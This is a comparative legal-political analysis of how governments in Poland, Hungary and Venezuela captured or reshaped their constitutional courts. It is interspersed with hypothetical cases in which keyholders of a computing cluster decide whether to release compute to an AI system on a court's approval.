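On 30 October the new judges entered the Tribunal's building, escorted by the state protection service. Korwin-Piotrowska announced that she was taking charge and suspended Święczkowski and his vice-president, Bartłomiej Sochański, for a month. Riot police held back protesters and stopped the two men from entering. Nawrocki turned back from an official trip to Senegal and arrived at the building during the night. He clashed physically and verbally with Korwin-Piotrowska there, according to Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026). He and Święczkowski called the takeover a coup d'état.

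Korwin-Piotrowska bases her claim to be in charge on a clause about who stands in for the Tribunal's president. Rzeczpospolita's *10 czy 8 sędziów* (2026) explains that the president may authorise another judge in advance, and that if he hasn't, his powers can pass to the judge with the longest service. Korwin-Piotrowska has the longest judicial career. Święczkowski's spokeswoman then produced a letter dated April 2026, in which he had authorised Stanisław Piotrowicz, a judge from the Law and Justice years, to replace him. The news site Wirtualna Polska noticed that the letter had no stamp or registry number, only Święczkowski's signature, and asked whether he had written it in April, which could determine who controls the Tribunal.

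Lawyers did not divide simply along party lines. Four former presidents of the Tribunal sided with the new judges. Their *Statement by Former Presidents of the Constitutional Tribunal on the Crisis* (Safjan, Stępień and colleagues, 2026) calls the judges lawfully appointed and their steps necessary to restore the Tribunal. The head of the national bar council, however, said Święczkowski was still the Tribunal's president under the law in force.

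### Eight of fifteen, or eight of twelve

On 3 November Korwin-Piotrowska convened the General Assembly, which can lift a judge's immunity from prosecution. The eight new judges came and the other seven stayed away. The statute requires at least two-thirds of the "general number" of judges to be present. Two-thirds of fifteen is ten, so eight would not be enough.

Patyra argued instead that the general number means the fifteen seats minus any judges who can't legally take part. He subtracted Święczkowski and Sochański, because Korwin-Piotrowska had suspended them, and Jarosław Wyrembak, who holds one of the three seats in dispute since 2015. That left twelve, and two-thirds of twelve is eight. The eight judges in the room voted unanimously that they had a quorum.

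This method is flawed because the result depends on who draws up the list. Święczkowski recognises ten judges: the seven who reject the takeover and the three whom Nawrocki swore in. Patyra's method would set the quorum for that list at seven, so Święczkowski's side could hold a valid assembly without any of the new judges.

| Judges counted | Number | Two-thirds | Who can meet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
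| All fifteen seats | 15 | 10 | Neither side |
| Patyra's list | 12 | 8 | The eight new judges |
| Święczkowski's list | 10 | 7 | The seven who reject the takeover |

The count of fifteen is the most natural reading of the statute, and it gives neither side the power to act alone. This is a problem for the new judges, but it also supports their case, because it would let seven judges paralyse the Tribunal by not attending. The suspension is a further difficulty, because Korwin-Piotrowska's own order removed two people from the count. Without it, Patyra's method would have given fourteen judges and a quorum of ten. The statute also requires the Tribunal's president to be present for most resolutions, so the assembly was valid only if she was already exercising the president's powers.

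The 2016 meeting and the later assembly followed much the same course. In each case, a newly installed head of the Tribunal called a meeting at short notice, many judges did not take part in the vote, and those who did decided that there were enough of them. Law and Justice accepted the vote by six judges in 2016, so it is in a weak position to object to small meetings, but that doesn't make the later assembly lawful.

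### After the first month

The assembly met again on 17 November. naTemat's *Zakaz wyjazdu, poręczenie, wezwania. Prof. Chmaj wyjaśnia, co teraz czeka Święczkowskiego* says the judges lifted both men's immunity and suspended them, but didn't allow their arrest. In Nasz Dziennik's *Święczkowski* (2026), Święczkowski replies that no General Assembly had taken place and that he was therefore not suspended. He was glad the judges had refused to have him detained, but said a decision to detain him wouldn't have bound anyone either.

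Korwin-Piotrowska's original one-month order was due to expire at the end of November. On 26 November a disciplinary panel of three new judges replaced it with a twelve-month suspension. Two of the three, Markiewicz and Taborowski, had never sworn an oath before Nawrocki. Rzeczpospolita's *Zawieszenie Święczkowskiego. TK zarządził przerwę w czynnościach służbowych na 12 miesięcy* (2026) reports that one of Święczkowski's lawyers asked the panel to bar both men from taking part rather than recuse them, because "you cannot recuse someone who is not a judge". As a precaution, he also asked them to recuse themselves. The third member, Bentkowska, had sworn her oath before Nawrocki, but the lawyer objected that she would be judging her own case.

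Berek called off a parallel hearing for Sochański because Rafał Wojciechowski, one of two older judges drawn by lot for that panel, said he was on leave. While Święczkowski's panel considered his case in another building, he stood outside the Tribunal and told the police to let him in.

By early December the new judges were running the Tribunal from day to day. On 4 December all eight adopted a resolution that would assign judges to cases in alphabetical order, with written reasons for any exception. Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) reports their complaint that earlier presidents had often broken the statutory rules for choosing panels. The reform would limit the president's power over panels, which had made Przyłębska's presidency so useful to her party. A leadership that only wanted a loyal court would have had little reason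 to give that power up. The reform's effect depends largely on how often the judges use the exception and whether they keep the rule when they dislike the panel it produces.

The same article still calls Święczkowski the president of the Tribunal, and he gave interviews in that role the same day. Tusk had already said that the Tribunal should speak up for the rights and safety of Polish women, after Nawrocki vetoed a bill that would have restored the abortion rules in force before 2020. Law and Justice had gone to the Tribunal in 2020 to avoid a vote in parliament, and its opponents now hoped the Tribunal would get them past a veto. A column in the same newspaper, Rzeczpospolita's *To bardzo zła informacja dla obywateli* (2026), objects that the government has begun to treat the Tribunal as one more stage of lawmaking.

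### The dispute over the oath

Most of the legal argument in 2026 is about whether a judge can take office without the president's involvement. Under the constitution, the Sejm elects the Tribunal's judges, and there is no mention of an oath. A 2016 statute requires them to swear one "before the President", and a judge who refuses gives up the seat.

Tusk's side says the president's part in the ceremony is purely formal. Korwin-Piotrowska goes further in Rzeczpospolita's interview *Sędzia Korwin-Piotrowska chodzi na pilates* (2026), arguing that the oath comes from tradition, not the constitution. If a president could refuse the oath to candidates he disliked, he would have a veto over appointments that the constitution gives to the Sejm alone. The Tribunal rejected such a veto in December 2015.

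Law and Justice and Nawrocki reply that a judge has to take the oath in the president's presence, and that the five gave up their seats by holding their own ceremony. They also accuse the coalition of breaking the rules by leaving seats vacant for so long, and they regard Berek as a politician with doubtful qualifications. They say that a government which treats some laws as binding and others as optional has abandoned the constitution, whatever its motives.

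Tusk's side has the better argument about the oath, since nothing in the constitution gives the president a choice. Its argument for the remedy is weaker, because even if Nawrocki broke the law by refusing the oaths, it doesn't follow that the five could cure the breach themselves. The three judges elected in October 2015 had an equally good claim against Duda, backed by a Tribunal judgment, and they never took office. The coalition calls its measures transitional justice, painful steps needed to restore the rule of law after an unlawful government. That may well be right in this case, but a majority that wanted to take over an honest court could say the same.

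### A compute order at three dates

In a hypothetical case, the keyholders of a Polish computing cluster receive two orders. One is to unlock it so that an AI system can read opposition politicians' messages before an election, which is plainly illegitimate. The other is to unlock it to find intruders in the electricity grid's control systems, which is legitimate. The Tribunal normally reviews laws rather than individual orders, so the case includes a statute that makes it the final court for orders about compute.

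In March 2016 the Tribunal still had an independent majority and would have struck down the surveillance order. Szydło would have called the judgment an opinion and left it out of the official journal. Under the plain rule, she would still have had no court approval to show the keyholders. But the keyholders would have been in a weaker position than they are in theory, because the prime minister would have been telling the country that the ruling they relied on did not exist. A university might have refused the order while a data-centre company that depended on government contracts complied.

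Twelve judges would have upheld the grid order under a statute that required thirteen, and their judgment would have taken effect only on publication. If Szydło's government had withheld it like the other judgments of that spring, the keyholders would have had no final judgment and the cluster would have stayed locked. If the government had published only this judgment, it would have conceded that twelve judges could sit. Either way, the government would have had a second veto after the court had ruled. If the Tribunal had followed the statute, a full bench would have waited six months before hearing the case, by which time the intruders could have achieved their aim.

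By 2018 no formal obstacle remained. Przyłębska would have assigned the surveillance case to a panel, the panel would have upheld the order, and the government would have published the judgment within days. The keyholders would then have had to unlock the cluster. A keyholder who noticed a disputed judge on the panel would have had no grounds to refuse, because the plain rule requires only that the court uphold the order, regardless of how its judges were appointed.

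The panel might not have approved the programme, since none of its rulings from those years authorised anything as blatant as spying on opponents during a campaign. But a government rarely has to ask so bluntly. It could have described the programme as counter-intelligence, kept the list of targets secret and let an allied body bring the case, just as the judicial council brought its own. The panel would also have been right to approve the grid order, and a keyholder could not have told from the two approvals which order was legitimate.

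In November 2026 the keyholders would have had to decide which group of judges was the court. Suppose Tusk's government issues the grid order, a panel appointed by Korwin-Piotrowska upholds it, and Święczkowski declares the judgment void. Under the plain rule, keyholders follow the highest competent court under the law in force, but both leaders say they head that court. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the data-centre company and the regulator might accept the new judges while the university and the auditor side with Święczkowski. The fifth keyholder, a body in an allied country, would then have the deciding vote. If it waited for the Poles to settle their dispute, a legitimate order would fail. If the case involved the surveillance order instead, the same foreign vote could cause a false release. Szczerbiak warns that the conflict may leave Poland with a system in which a court's authority depends on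 political allegiance, and keyholders would then have to choose sides too.

Keyholders would probably look for practical signs of which court was the real one, such as who occupied the building, who ran the Tribunal's website and whose judgments appeared in the official journal. Police guarded the building against Święczkowski, the new judges were posting their notices on the website, and Tusk's government controlled the journal. Keyholders who relied on those signs would follow whichever judges the government preferred, even though the court is supposed to check the government's orders.

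Both sides recognize the same seven of the fifteen judges: the three new ones whom Nawrocki swore in and four longer-serving ones, Piotrowicz, Wojciechowski, Jakub Stelina and Wojciech Sych. A panel of these seven would avoid the dispute over membership, but the two sides also disagree about who has the power to assign it a case.

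## Hungary's Constitutional Court from 2010 to 2026

Hungary's government took over its Constitutional Court without disputed oaths or unpublished judgments. In April 2010, Fidesz, the national-conservative party led by Viktor Orbán, and a small allied party won about 53 percent of the vote, which the electoral system turned into just over two-thirds of the seats in Parliament. Parliament has a single chamber and can amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote. Each change to the Court over the next three years followed the required procedure, so there was never any doubt about who its judges were.

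*How to Evade the Constitution* (Scheppele 2012) ranks the Court among the most powerful in the world in the 1990s. Anyone could ask it to strike down a law, even one that did not affect them, and successive governments tried to follow its decisions.

### How one party came to choose the judges

Before 2010, a committee with one member from each party in Parliament nominated constitutional judges, and Parliament elected them by a two-thirds vote. Even a government with two-thirds of the seats needed support from other parties on the committee. In July 2010 Fidesz amended the constitution so that each party's share of the committee matched its share of Parliament, which allowed Fidesz to nominate and elect judges alone.

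In 2011 Parliament enlarged the Court from 11 judges to 15. The four new seats and three scheduled vacancies let Orbán's government name seven judges in its first year and a half. The older judges could still outvote the new ones until early 2013, when further vacancies gave the government's choices a majority.

Fidesz also made its appointments last longer. The new constitution raised judges' terms from nine to 12 years, and in 2013 Parliament abolished the rule that they retire at 70. Zoltai (2026), in *Alkotmánybíróság*, reports that Parliament did this to keep in office five judges elected after 2010.

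### The 98 percent tax and the loss of jurisdiction

In 2010 Parliament imposed a 98 percent tax on large severance payments to public employees and backdated it to the start of the year. The Court struck the tax down that October. The same day, the leader of the Fidesz group in Parliament proposed a constitutional amendment to limit the Court's powers, and Parliament passed it in November.

From then on, the Court could review budget and tax laws only for breaches of the rights to life and human dignity, protection of personal data, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and of rights tied to citizenship. The list left out the rights to property and equal treatment, which taxpayers would usually rely on. Parliament then passed the tax again and backdated it by five years.

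In May 2011 the judges undid part of this by holding that taxing payments from before 2010 violated human dignity, a right they could still enforce. They left the tax on payments made in 2010 in place. A court that has lost part of its jurisdiction can still protect people if its judges are willing to interpret the remaining rights broadly, but it can't do so reliably.

The governing parties passed a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, in April 2011 without the support of any opposition party. It took effect on 1 January 2012 and kept the limit on the Court's review of budget and tax laws for as long as public debt exceeded half of national income. It also ended the rule that anyone could challenge any law. People could instead bring a complaint about a law or court decision that affected them personally. Scheppele admires the new procedure because it let individuals challenge court decisions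 for the first time. But she points out that the procedure made it much harder for the Court to reach questions about the separation of powers or to annul a law before it did much damage.

### Decision 33/2012 and the judges who did not return

The government also wanted to replace the leadership of the ordinary courts. From January 2012, a new law made judges retire at the pension age, generally 62, instead of at 70. According to government figures cited in the Hungarian Constitutional Court's *Decision 33/2012.(VII. 17.) AB* (2012), the law affected 274 judges, of whom 228 had lost their posts by the end of June and 46 were due to leave by the end of the year. Because Hungarian judges are promoted with age, the law removed the most senior ones. By Scheppele's count, they included a quarter of the judges on the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, and nearly half the presidents of the appeal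 and county courts. A new National Judicial Office had almost unlimited power to name their replacements. Its head, Tünde Handó, was a close friend of the Orbán family.

On 16 July 2012 the Constitutional Court ruled the change unconstitutional because removing judges so suddenly interfered with their independence. The Fundamental Law also required judges to leave at the "general retirement age", but pension law set different ages for people born in different years, so there was no general age. The Court annulled the provisions from 1 January, as if they had never been in force.

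The judges had split evenly, with one not taking part, and the side with the Court's president prevailed. Scheppele notes that all of Orbán's new appointees dissented. Two dissenters argued that judicial independence protects a judge's decisions in particular cases but not the judge's job. Scheppele replies that, under that reading, the government could dismiss judges as soon as they left the courtroom. She has more sympathy for three others, who pointed out that the constitution's transitional provisions also contained the retirement rule and said the Court couldn't review the constitution. The decision annulled only the ordinary law and left those provisions in place.

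Orbán responded that "the system remains", and Scheppele explains that he was right because the Court annulled the law but not the presidential orders that had dismissed the judges. It had no power to cancel all of those orders, but it could have cancelled the ones against the judges who brought the case. President János Áder refused to withdraw any of the orders.

Handó told the dismissed judges to go to the labour courts, although it was unclear whether those courts could overrule a presidential order. She could also transfer labour court judges to worse posts without giving reasons. A week later she promised the replacements that they would keep their jobs whatever the labour courts decided. A dismissed judge who won could therefore end up in a remote court, or back in their old court with no cases.

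Scheppele also blames the Constitutional Court for waiting. The Court could have struck the law down before it took effect, or suspended it while the case was pending, but took about six months to rule on the first complaints. She calls this "new judicial deference", in which a court rules bravely on the law but gives the winners no useful remedy. Orbán could then cite the decision to foreign critics as proof that the Court was independent.

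Most of this account is convincing, except for Scheppele's suspicion that the government knew about the ruling in advance. She suspects this because Áder dismissed the last 46 judges on 7 July, just before the ruling came out. But the law started those judges' discharge period on 1 July, so Áder may simply have been following the timetable. It also seems unlikely that the older judges meant their ruling to fail, since they won only on a tie and against strong dissents.

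Scheppele made her prediction within a month of the decision, and it proved largely correct. After the European Union's top court also ruled against Hungary, Parliament passed a softer law in 2013 that offered the judges reinstatement or compensation. Most took the compensation, and former court presidents could return to their old posts only if those posts were still vacant.

### The Fourth Amendment of 2013

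The government had already found ways to avoid the effect of Court rulings. According to Scheppele, the Court ruled against it three times in December 2011, but only one of those rulings had any real effect. The government withdrew one of the laws at issue and passed it again once the Court could no longer review it. It escaped another ruling by amending the constitution.

Parliament used the second method on a much larger scale in the Fourth Amendment, passed on 11 March 2013. In the preceding months the Court had struck down rules that punished people for living in public places, a narrow legal definition of the family, and a ban on campaign advertising in commercial broadcasting. The amendment wrote versions of all three into the constitution, so such laws could be constitutional by April.

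The amendment also voided the Court's decisions from before the Fundamental Law took effect, including its case law from the 1990s. It added Article 24(5), which lets the Court check only whether Parliament followed the right procedure in passing a constitutional amendment, not what the amendment does.

The government defended these changes in a 2013 background document. It said that most of the amendment only moved existing transitional provisions into the main text. The Court had annulled many of those provisions in December 2012 because they were not properly part of the constitution, and the government said Parliament was fixing that defect. It also said that Article 24(5) confirmed the Court's own practice of declining to review the content of amendments. It argued that the judges would be freer to interpret the new text without the old case law, and could still reach the same conclusions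 as before.

The first argument is fair for the transitional provisions, but not for the rules on homelessness, the family and advertising, which the Court had rejected because of their content. The second is accurate about earlier practice, but in December 2012 the Court had hinted that amendments might be subject to some limits on content, and Article 24(5) closed off that possibility. The third proved mostly right, as the Court held later in 2013 that it could still use its old reasoning where the new text matched the old.

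Fidesz didn't override every ruling. It gave up compulsory voter registration after the Court struck it down in January 2013. But Fidesz chose to accept that ruling, and the Court does little to limit a government that can choose which rulings to accept.

### Tisza's two-thirds majority

In April 2026 a new centre-right party, Tisza, ended 16 years of Fidesz rule and won its own two-thirds majority. Its leader, Péter Magyar, became prime minister and faced a constitutional court whose judges had all taken office under Fidesz. The court's president, Péter Polt, had been chief prosecutor.

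The Court had trouble functioning even before Tisza changed its membership. *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt* (Kovács, 2026) describes a quorum rule that requires two-thirds of the judges in office to be present. With all 15 seats filled, six absences stop the Court from ruling, and in June recusals left it unable to rule.

On 13 July Parliament passed the 17th Amendment, which restored the retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges. One sentence of it ended the term of Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, a former president of the Constitutional Court. The amendment also barred people who had served 12 years in Parliament from standing again, and ended the mandate of any constitutional judge who had served that long. This removed Csaba Hende, who had joined the Court in 2025. On 27 July Parliament elected Tisza's nominee, the law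 professor Pál Sonnevend, to replace him, according to Népszava's *Sonnevend Pált megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság tagjának* (2026).

Fidesz challenged the removal of Sulyok, the limit on parliamentary service and the retirement age, and the Court rejected all three challenges on 17 August. Sonnevend was the only judge Tisza had chosen by then. The other 14 had all joined the Court while Fidesz governed, though a few had also had the support of a small opposition party. The 14 included Polt and the three other judges over 70, who stayed until 1 September.

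The Court rejected the challenges because of Article 24(5). Zoltai (2026) explains in *Mindegyik Fidesz-beadványt elutasította az Alkotmánybíróság, Baka András elfoglalhatja Magyarország köztársasági elnöki székét* that Parliament had passed the amendment by the required majority, the president had signed it and the official journal had published it. The judges said they had no power to examine the amendment's content or its hidden purpose, and that Hungary has no "eternity clause" that puts parts of a constitution beyond amendment. Three days earlier, the Court had published a similar ruling on the 16th Amendment, according to Népszava's *Döntött az Alkotmánybíróság, a kekvák ügyében elutasította a Fidesz kérését* (2026).

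Fidesz had therefore lost because of a restriction that it had written into the constitution 13 years earlier. It tried to avoid the restriction by arguing that a decision about one named person isn't a constitutional amendment. Windisch and Haszán report in *Minden fideszes beadványt elkaszált az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) that Sulyok had already tried the same argument without success.

Five judges wrote dissents, including Handó, who had joined the Court after leaving the National Judicial Office, and Polt. Three of the five were about to lose their seats under the amendment.

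### Restoring the Court or repeating the pattern

The government presents the age limit as a return to normal. Gondola's *Lejárt négy alkotmánybíró megbízatása kedden* (2026) quotes the official reasoning that the limit applied from the Court's creation until 2013 and that Fidesz abolished it to keep its own nominees in office. Fidesz calls the departures a "beheading" of the Court.

Fidesz argued in its petition that an election winner may use Parliament's powers but may not treat its programme as the people's unlimited will to make a constitution. This is hardly consistent with Fidesz having passed the Fundamental Law alone, but it's still a good argument. Fidesz also had to explain why Sulyok's case differed from that of András Baka, who lost his post as president of the Supreme Court when Fidesz replaced that court with the Kúria. It said Baka's removal followed from a reorganisation,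 while the amendment against Sulyok concerned only one man. The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled in Baka's favour, and in August 2026 he was in line to replace Sulyok.

The editors of the human rights journal Fundamentum, who want the Court rebuilt, say the age limit is much closer to the forced retirements of 2012 than to a genuine restoration. In both cases a government removed judges at short notice and cited age when it really objected to their loyalties. The editors also object that judges who helped dismantle constitutional democracy keep their seats if they are young enough. They would have preferred a public procedure to examine whether each judge had seriously betrayed the office.

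Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek are lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (2026), they argue that the amendment should have ended the terms of all judges whom one party had chosen without meaningful opposition involvement. This would have removed more judges, but on grounds that match the complaint. They also object that the public had only five days to comment, and that the 12-year limit will affect opposition members most at the next election.

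| Feature of the Court | Fidesz, 2010–2013 | Tisza, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition role in choosing judges | Abolished | Not restored |
| Number of judges | Raised from 11 to 15 | Unchanged |
| Review of budget and tax laws | Mostly abolished | Restored |
| Who elects the Court's president | Parliament | The judges |
| Length of a judge's term | Raised from 9 to 12 years | Cut back to 9 years |
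| Retirement at 70 | Abolished | Restored at once, removing four judges |
| Review of what amendments do | Forbidden | Still forbidden |

The changes to the Court's powers support Tisza's account. Restoring review of budget and tax laws exposes the new government to defeats that Orbán's government had made almost impossible. Letting the judges choose their own president gives up another means of influence over the Court, although infoGyőr's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság új elnöke* (2026) reports that they used this power on 2 November to elect Sonnevend.

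The way judges are chosen supports the critics. In September Parliament elected five more judges, all nominated by Tisza, according to infoGyőr (2026). Four filled the seats of the judges over 70, and the fifth was elected to a seat that falls vacant in November. Sereg (2026), in *Alkotmánybíró-választások után*, notes that Parliament used the old system and gave the opposition no share. Tisza has now chosen six of the 15 judges. It could gain a majority through ordinary vacancies, under the same rules that Fidesz used.

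Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the removals perilous but necessary. It is too early to say whether they repeat the pattern. The government has promised a new constitution after wide consultation and a referendum. The changes of 2026 will look like a repair if that constitution gives other parties a real say in choosing judges, but if it keeps one-party selection, the next two-thirds majority will be able to do the same again.

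### A compute order in 2013 and in August 2026

Suppose that in spring 2013 Parliament taxes data centres in computing time instead of money. The government orders the keyholders to unlock part of a cluster so that an AI system can produce propaganda for Fidesz before the 2014 election. This order is illegitimate because it uses state power to favour one party in an election.

The Constitutional Court can barely review tax laws. If the AI system used voters' personal data, the Court could hear the case, because data protection is one of the grounds on which it can still review such laws. Otherwise it would have to dismiss the challenge without deciding whether the order was lawful. Under the plain rule, a dismissal doesn't count as approval, so the cluster would stay locked.

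Under an approval rule, the government's own restriction would thus work against it. In the retirement case, the law was in force while the judges deliberated, so delay helped the government. When keyholders wait for approval, delay hurts the government instead. But they would also have to refuse legitimate orders under the same law, such as one to model how a bank failure would affect the budget, possibly until 2026.

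The government could reply, with good reason, that the plain rule refers to the highest *competent* court, which might be the Kúria if the Constitutional Court has no jurisdiction. The Kúria can check whether an order complies with a statute but can't strike the statute down. It would uphold the order because the tax law required it, and the keyholders would have to unlock the cluster. Removing a subject from one court's jurisdiction can therefore produce either a false refusal or a false release, depending on how keyholders interpret "competent".

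A government with two-thirds of the seats could also remove the doubt by amending the constitution to require keyholders to release compute whenever the government needs it for public information. The Constitutional Court could check only how Parliament had passed the amendment. The judges would then have to review the propaganda order against a constitution that authorised it. Even honest judges would have little basis for striking it down, so there would be a false release even though the court had not been captured.

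In July 2026 Parliament could have put an order to the keyholders in the constitution, as it did with Sulyok's removal. Suppose a sentence in the 17th Amendment required them to unlock a cluster for the new authority for recovering state assets, so that it could trace public money hidden abroad. The purpose is legitimate. Fidesz challenges the sentence, and on 17 August the Court dismisses the case for lack of jurisdiction.

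The keyholders would then face heavy pressure to treat the dismissal as an approval. After the real ruling, Magyar posted a single word, "tick", as if checking an item off a list. Even Zoltai, who explains that the judges did not examine the amendment's content, writes that the Court "approved" the retirement age and the limit on parliamentary service. A data-centre company that read the news might well unlock its share of the key.

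Under the plain rule, the keyholders would be wrong to unlock the cluster after the Court merely dismissed a challenge to the order, and their refusal would block a legitimate order. But if they counted such dismissals as approvals, any government with a two-thirds majority could unlock the cluster by writing its order into the constitution. The Court would have dismissed the challenge on the same grounds if the constitution had told the keyholders to unlock the cluster so that the government could read opposition politicians' messages.

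## Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal and the powers of the National Assembly

Captured courts in Poland and Hungary mostly approved what the government had already decided to do, but Venezuela's judges went further. In March 2017, responding to a question from a state oil company that needed the elected legislature's approval for its contracts, they announced that they would exercise the legislature's powers themselves.

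The Supreme Tribunal of Justice is divided into chambers, including an Electoral Chamber that hears election disputes. Its Constitutional Chamber, which had seven judges in 2017, can strike down laws and makes the final interpretation of the constitution. The National Assembly, which had 167 deputies that year, passes laws and elects the Tribunal's judges. The coalition that supported President Hugo Chávez, and his successor Nicolás Maduro after Chávez died in 2013, dominated the Assembly from 2000 until the end of 2015.

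### Three rounds of appointments

A 2004 law raised the number of judges from 20 to 32, and the governing coalition filled the 12 new seats. The law required a two-thirds vote in the Assembly to elect a judge but allowed a simple majority after repeated failed attempts. *The Supreme Court of Justice of Venezuela* (Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán, 2017), a report for the International Commission of Jurists, describes two later rounds of appointments that followed bad election results for the government. In September 2010 the government lost its two-thirds majority, and the outgoing Assembly appointed nine judges before the new deputies arrived in January. At least five of the nine had been deputies for the ruling party.

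On 6 December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly. Thirteen Supreme Tribunal judges had already agreed to retire early, and on 23 December the outgoing Assembly appointed their successors by simple majority, before the new deputies took their seats on 5 January. Two of the 13 former judges later told an Assembly committee that officials had pressured all of them to leave a year before their terms ended. Their testimony helped the opposition, which controlled the committee and wanted to undo the appointments, but the timing supports it.

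Poland's Tribunal had blocked part of a similar attempt earlier that month, but in Venezuela the court that might have heard such a complaint was the one the outgoing majority had just finished filling.

### The contempt doctrine

A week after the appointments, the Electoral Chamber suspended the results of the election in the state of Amazonas. The evidence was a recording circulating on social media in which an official in the state governor's office seemed to discuss paying people to vote for the opposition. The provisional order kept four deputies, three of them from the opposition, out of the Assembly. The opposition had won 112 of the 167 seats, the minimum for the two-thirds majority needed to convene an assembly to write a new constitution. Its remaining 109 deputies made up two-thirds only if the total was taken as the 163 seated deputies.

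The Assembly swore in the three opposition deputies anyway on 6 January 2016. Five days later the Electoral Chamber held the Assembly's leaders in contempt and voided everything the Assembly had done or would do while the three remained. The Assembly removed them on 13 January but swore them in again in July, and in September the Constitutional Chamber confirmed that every act of the Assembly, including any law it passed, was void.

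On 9 January 2017 the Assembly tried to end the dispute by removing the three deputies again, but the Constitutional Chamber rejected the attempt. The Assembly had elected new leaders four days earlier, while it was in contempt, so the judges considered that election void. They concluded that the new leaders had no authority to hold the session that would have ended the contempt. By this reasoning, only the previous leaders could have held a valid vote, and their term was over. The judges also treated the attempt as an admission that nearly all the Assembly's acts had been void.

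The Electoral Chamber still had not decided whether anyone in Amazonas had bought votes. A provisional order about a few seats had become a permanent bar on the whole legislature, and the judges who imposed that bar also decided whether it could end.

### Ruling 155

On 21 March 2017 the Assembly passed a resolution asking the Organization of American States (OAS) to apply its Democratic Charter, a treaty-like commitment to elected government, to Venezuela. A pro-government deputy challenged the resolution the next day. The Constitutional Chamber issued ruling 155 in response on 28 March.

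The judges annulled the resolution and described the deputies' conduct as treason. They also told Maduro to take whatever civil, economic, military, criminal or other measures he thought necessary to prevent unrest, which could include revising existing laws. They held that deputies have immunity from prosecution only while they perform their constitutional functions, and that the Assembly's members therefore had no immunity, since it could perform none of those functions while in contempt.

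In *La consolidación de la dictadura judicial*, Brewer-Carías (2017), a Venezuelan constitutional lawyer and long-standing critic of the government, objects most convincingly to the court's procedure. The judges said they did not need to hear from the 90 deputies who had voted for the resolution because the case raised only a question of law. But they then found that the deputies had a "clear intention" to defy the constitution, and intention is a question of fact that requires evidence. They also issued temporary protective measures after deciding the case, when such measures had nothing left to protect.

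### Ruling 156 and the oil company's question

Under Article 33 of Venezuela's hydrocarbons law, the government needed the Assembly's prior approval to set up a joint oil venture, and the Assembly could change the terms. On 28 March 2017, the Corporación Venezolana del Petróleo, a subsidiary of the state oil company PDVSA, asked the Constitutional Chamber whether the government still needed this approval while the Assembly was in contempt. If so, it also asked whom the government should inform and whether the Assembly could still change the terms. The Tribunal Supremo de Justicia (2017) answered on 29 March.

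The company argued in its petition that an answer would strengthen legal certainty, but it did not claim that Article 33 was unclear. Legal certainty matters a good deal in a joint venture because a foreign partner invests for decades and has to consider who will govern later. A future opposition government could treat a venture that the Assembly had never approved as void. The government already controlled PDVSA and could have signed contracts without asking anyone, but a signature alone would not have removed that risk.

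The Assembly's approval thus worked much like a key. The judges let the government do without it and took over part of the Assembly's role. Ruling 156 contained four orders:

- The government could set up joint ventures without the Assembly, provided that it informed the Constitutional Chamber of the terms.
- The Assembly could not change those terms.
- The president could rewrite Article 33 under the state of emergency then in force.
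- While the contempt lasted, the Assembly's powers would be exercised "directly by this Chamber or by the body it designates".

The judges reasoned that the Assembly's contempt made its acts void, so it could not perform its duties, and that this amounted to an unconstitutional failure to act. They relied on Article 336(7) of the constitution, which lets the Chamber respond when the legislature fails to pass measures that the constitution requires. But Brewer-Carías (2017), in *El reparto de despojos*, points out that the article lets the judges set a deadline and, if necessary, give guidelines for correcting the failure, but not do the legislature's work themselves. The Assembly was also meeting and voting throughout this period, so the "failure" existed only because the judges had declared its votes void.

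Brewer-Carías adds that the company went to the wrong chamber. Questions about administrative statutes belong to the Political-Administrative Chamber, as the Constitutional Chamber had held in 2007 when it turned away a similar case about investment law. The company got around this rule by also asking about a constitutional clause that hardly needed interpreting. The clause gives the Assembly "everything else" that the constitution and the law assign to it.

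All seven judges signed the ruling. Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán list three of them among judges who belonged to the ruling party or had held government posts.

The judges could hardly have weighed the case properly in a day. The company seems to have prepared for longer, since its lawyers' power of attorney dates from 22 March. It would be strange to ask a court to bypass the legislature without some idea of how it would rule, though the date doesn't prove that the judges knew the request was coming.

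### The government's defence

*Argumentos sobre las sentencias del TSJ referidas a los actos inconstitucionales* (2017), an unsigned paper that reads like a government briefing, defends both rulings. It argues that the Assembly disabled itself by defying the courts, and that the state had to keep working even though a majority of deputies had chosen to break the law. On this view, the judges were protecting Venezuelans from having no parliament, and the Tribunal, as final interpreter of the constitution, was entitled to find a remedy for an unprecedented situation. The paper also accuses the opposition of inviting foreign intervention and presents talk of a judicial coup as part of the same plan.

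The complaint that the Assembly defied the court has some merit. The Assembly left the three seats empty for six months in 2016 and could have kept them empty until the Electoral Chamber ruled. Instead, it swore the deputies in a second time, knowing what the judges would say. A legislature that picks which judgments to obey weakens the courts, and Tusk's government in Poland has faced the same criticism.

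But this would justify excluding three deputies, or at most discounting their votes, not silencing all the others. The argument that the state needed a working parliament also fails, because the judges rejected the Assembly's attempt to comply in January. If they had accepted it, Venezuela would have had one again, with an opposition majority.

### What the judges took back

On 31 March the attorney general, Luisa Ortega Díaz, said on live television that the rulings were a rupture of the constitutional order. She had held the post for almost a decade and had been loyal to the government, so her objection was harder to dismiss than one from the opposition. Maduro treated the dispute as a disagreement between two state bodies and called a meeting of the National Defence Council that night. The council urged the Tribunal to clarify its rulings, and the judges did so the next day.

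In the Tribunal Supremo de Justicia's *Sentencia 158* (2017), the judges revoked two of the four orders in ruling 156. They blamed mistaken interpretations in the press and praised the public debate as a sign of robust democracy. They relied on an article of the civil procedure code that lets a court clarify a judgment but forbids it to revoke one. To get around this, they said the two orders had only ever been precautionary measures, which a court can change at any time. In ruling 157, they withdrew parts of ruling 155.

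| What the judges had decided | After 1 April 2017 |
|---|---|
| The Assembly's resolution on the Democratic Charter is void | Kept |
| The president may take whatever measures he thinks necessary | Withdrawn |
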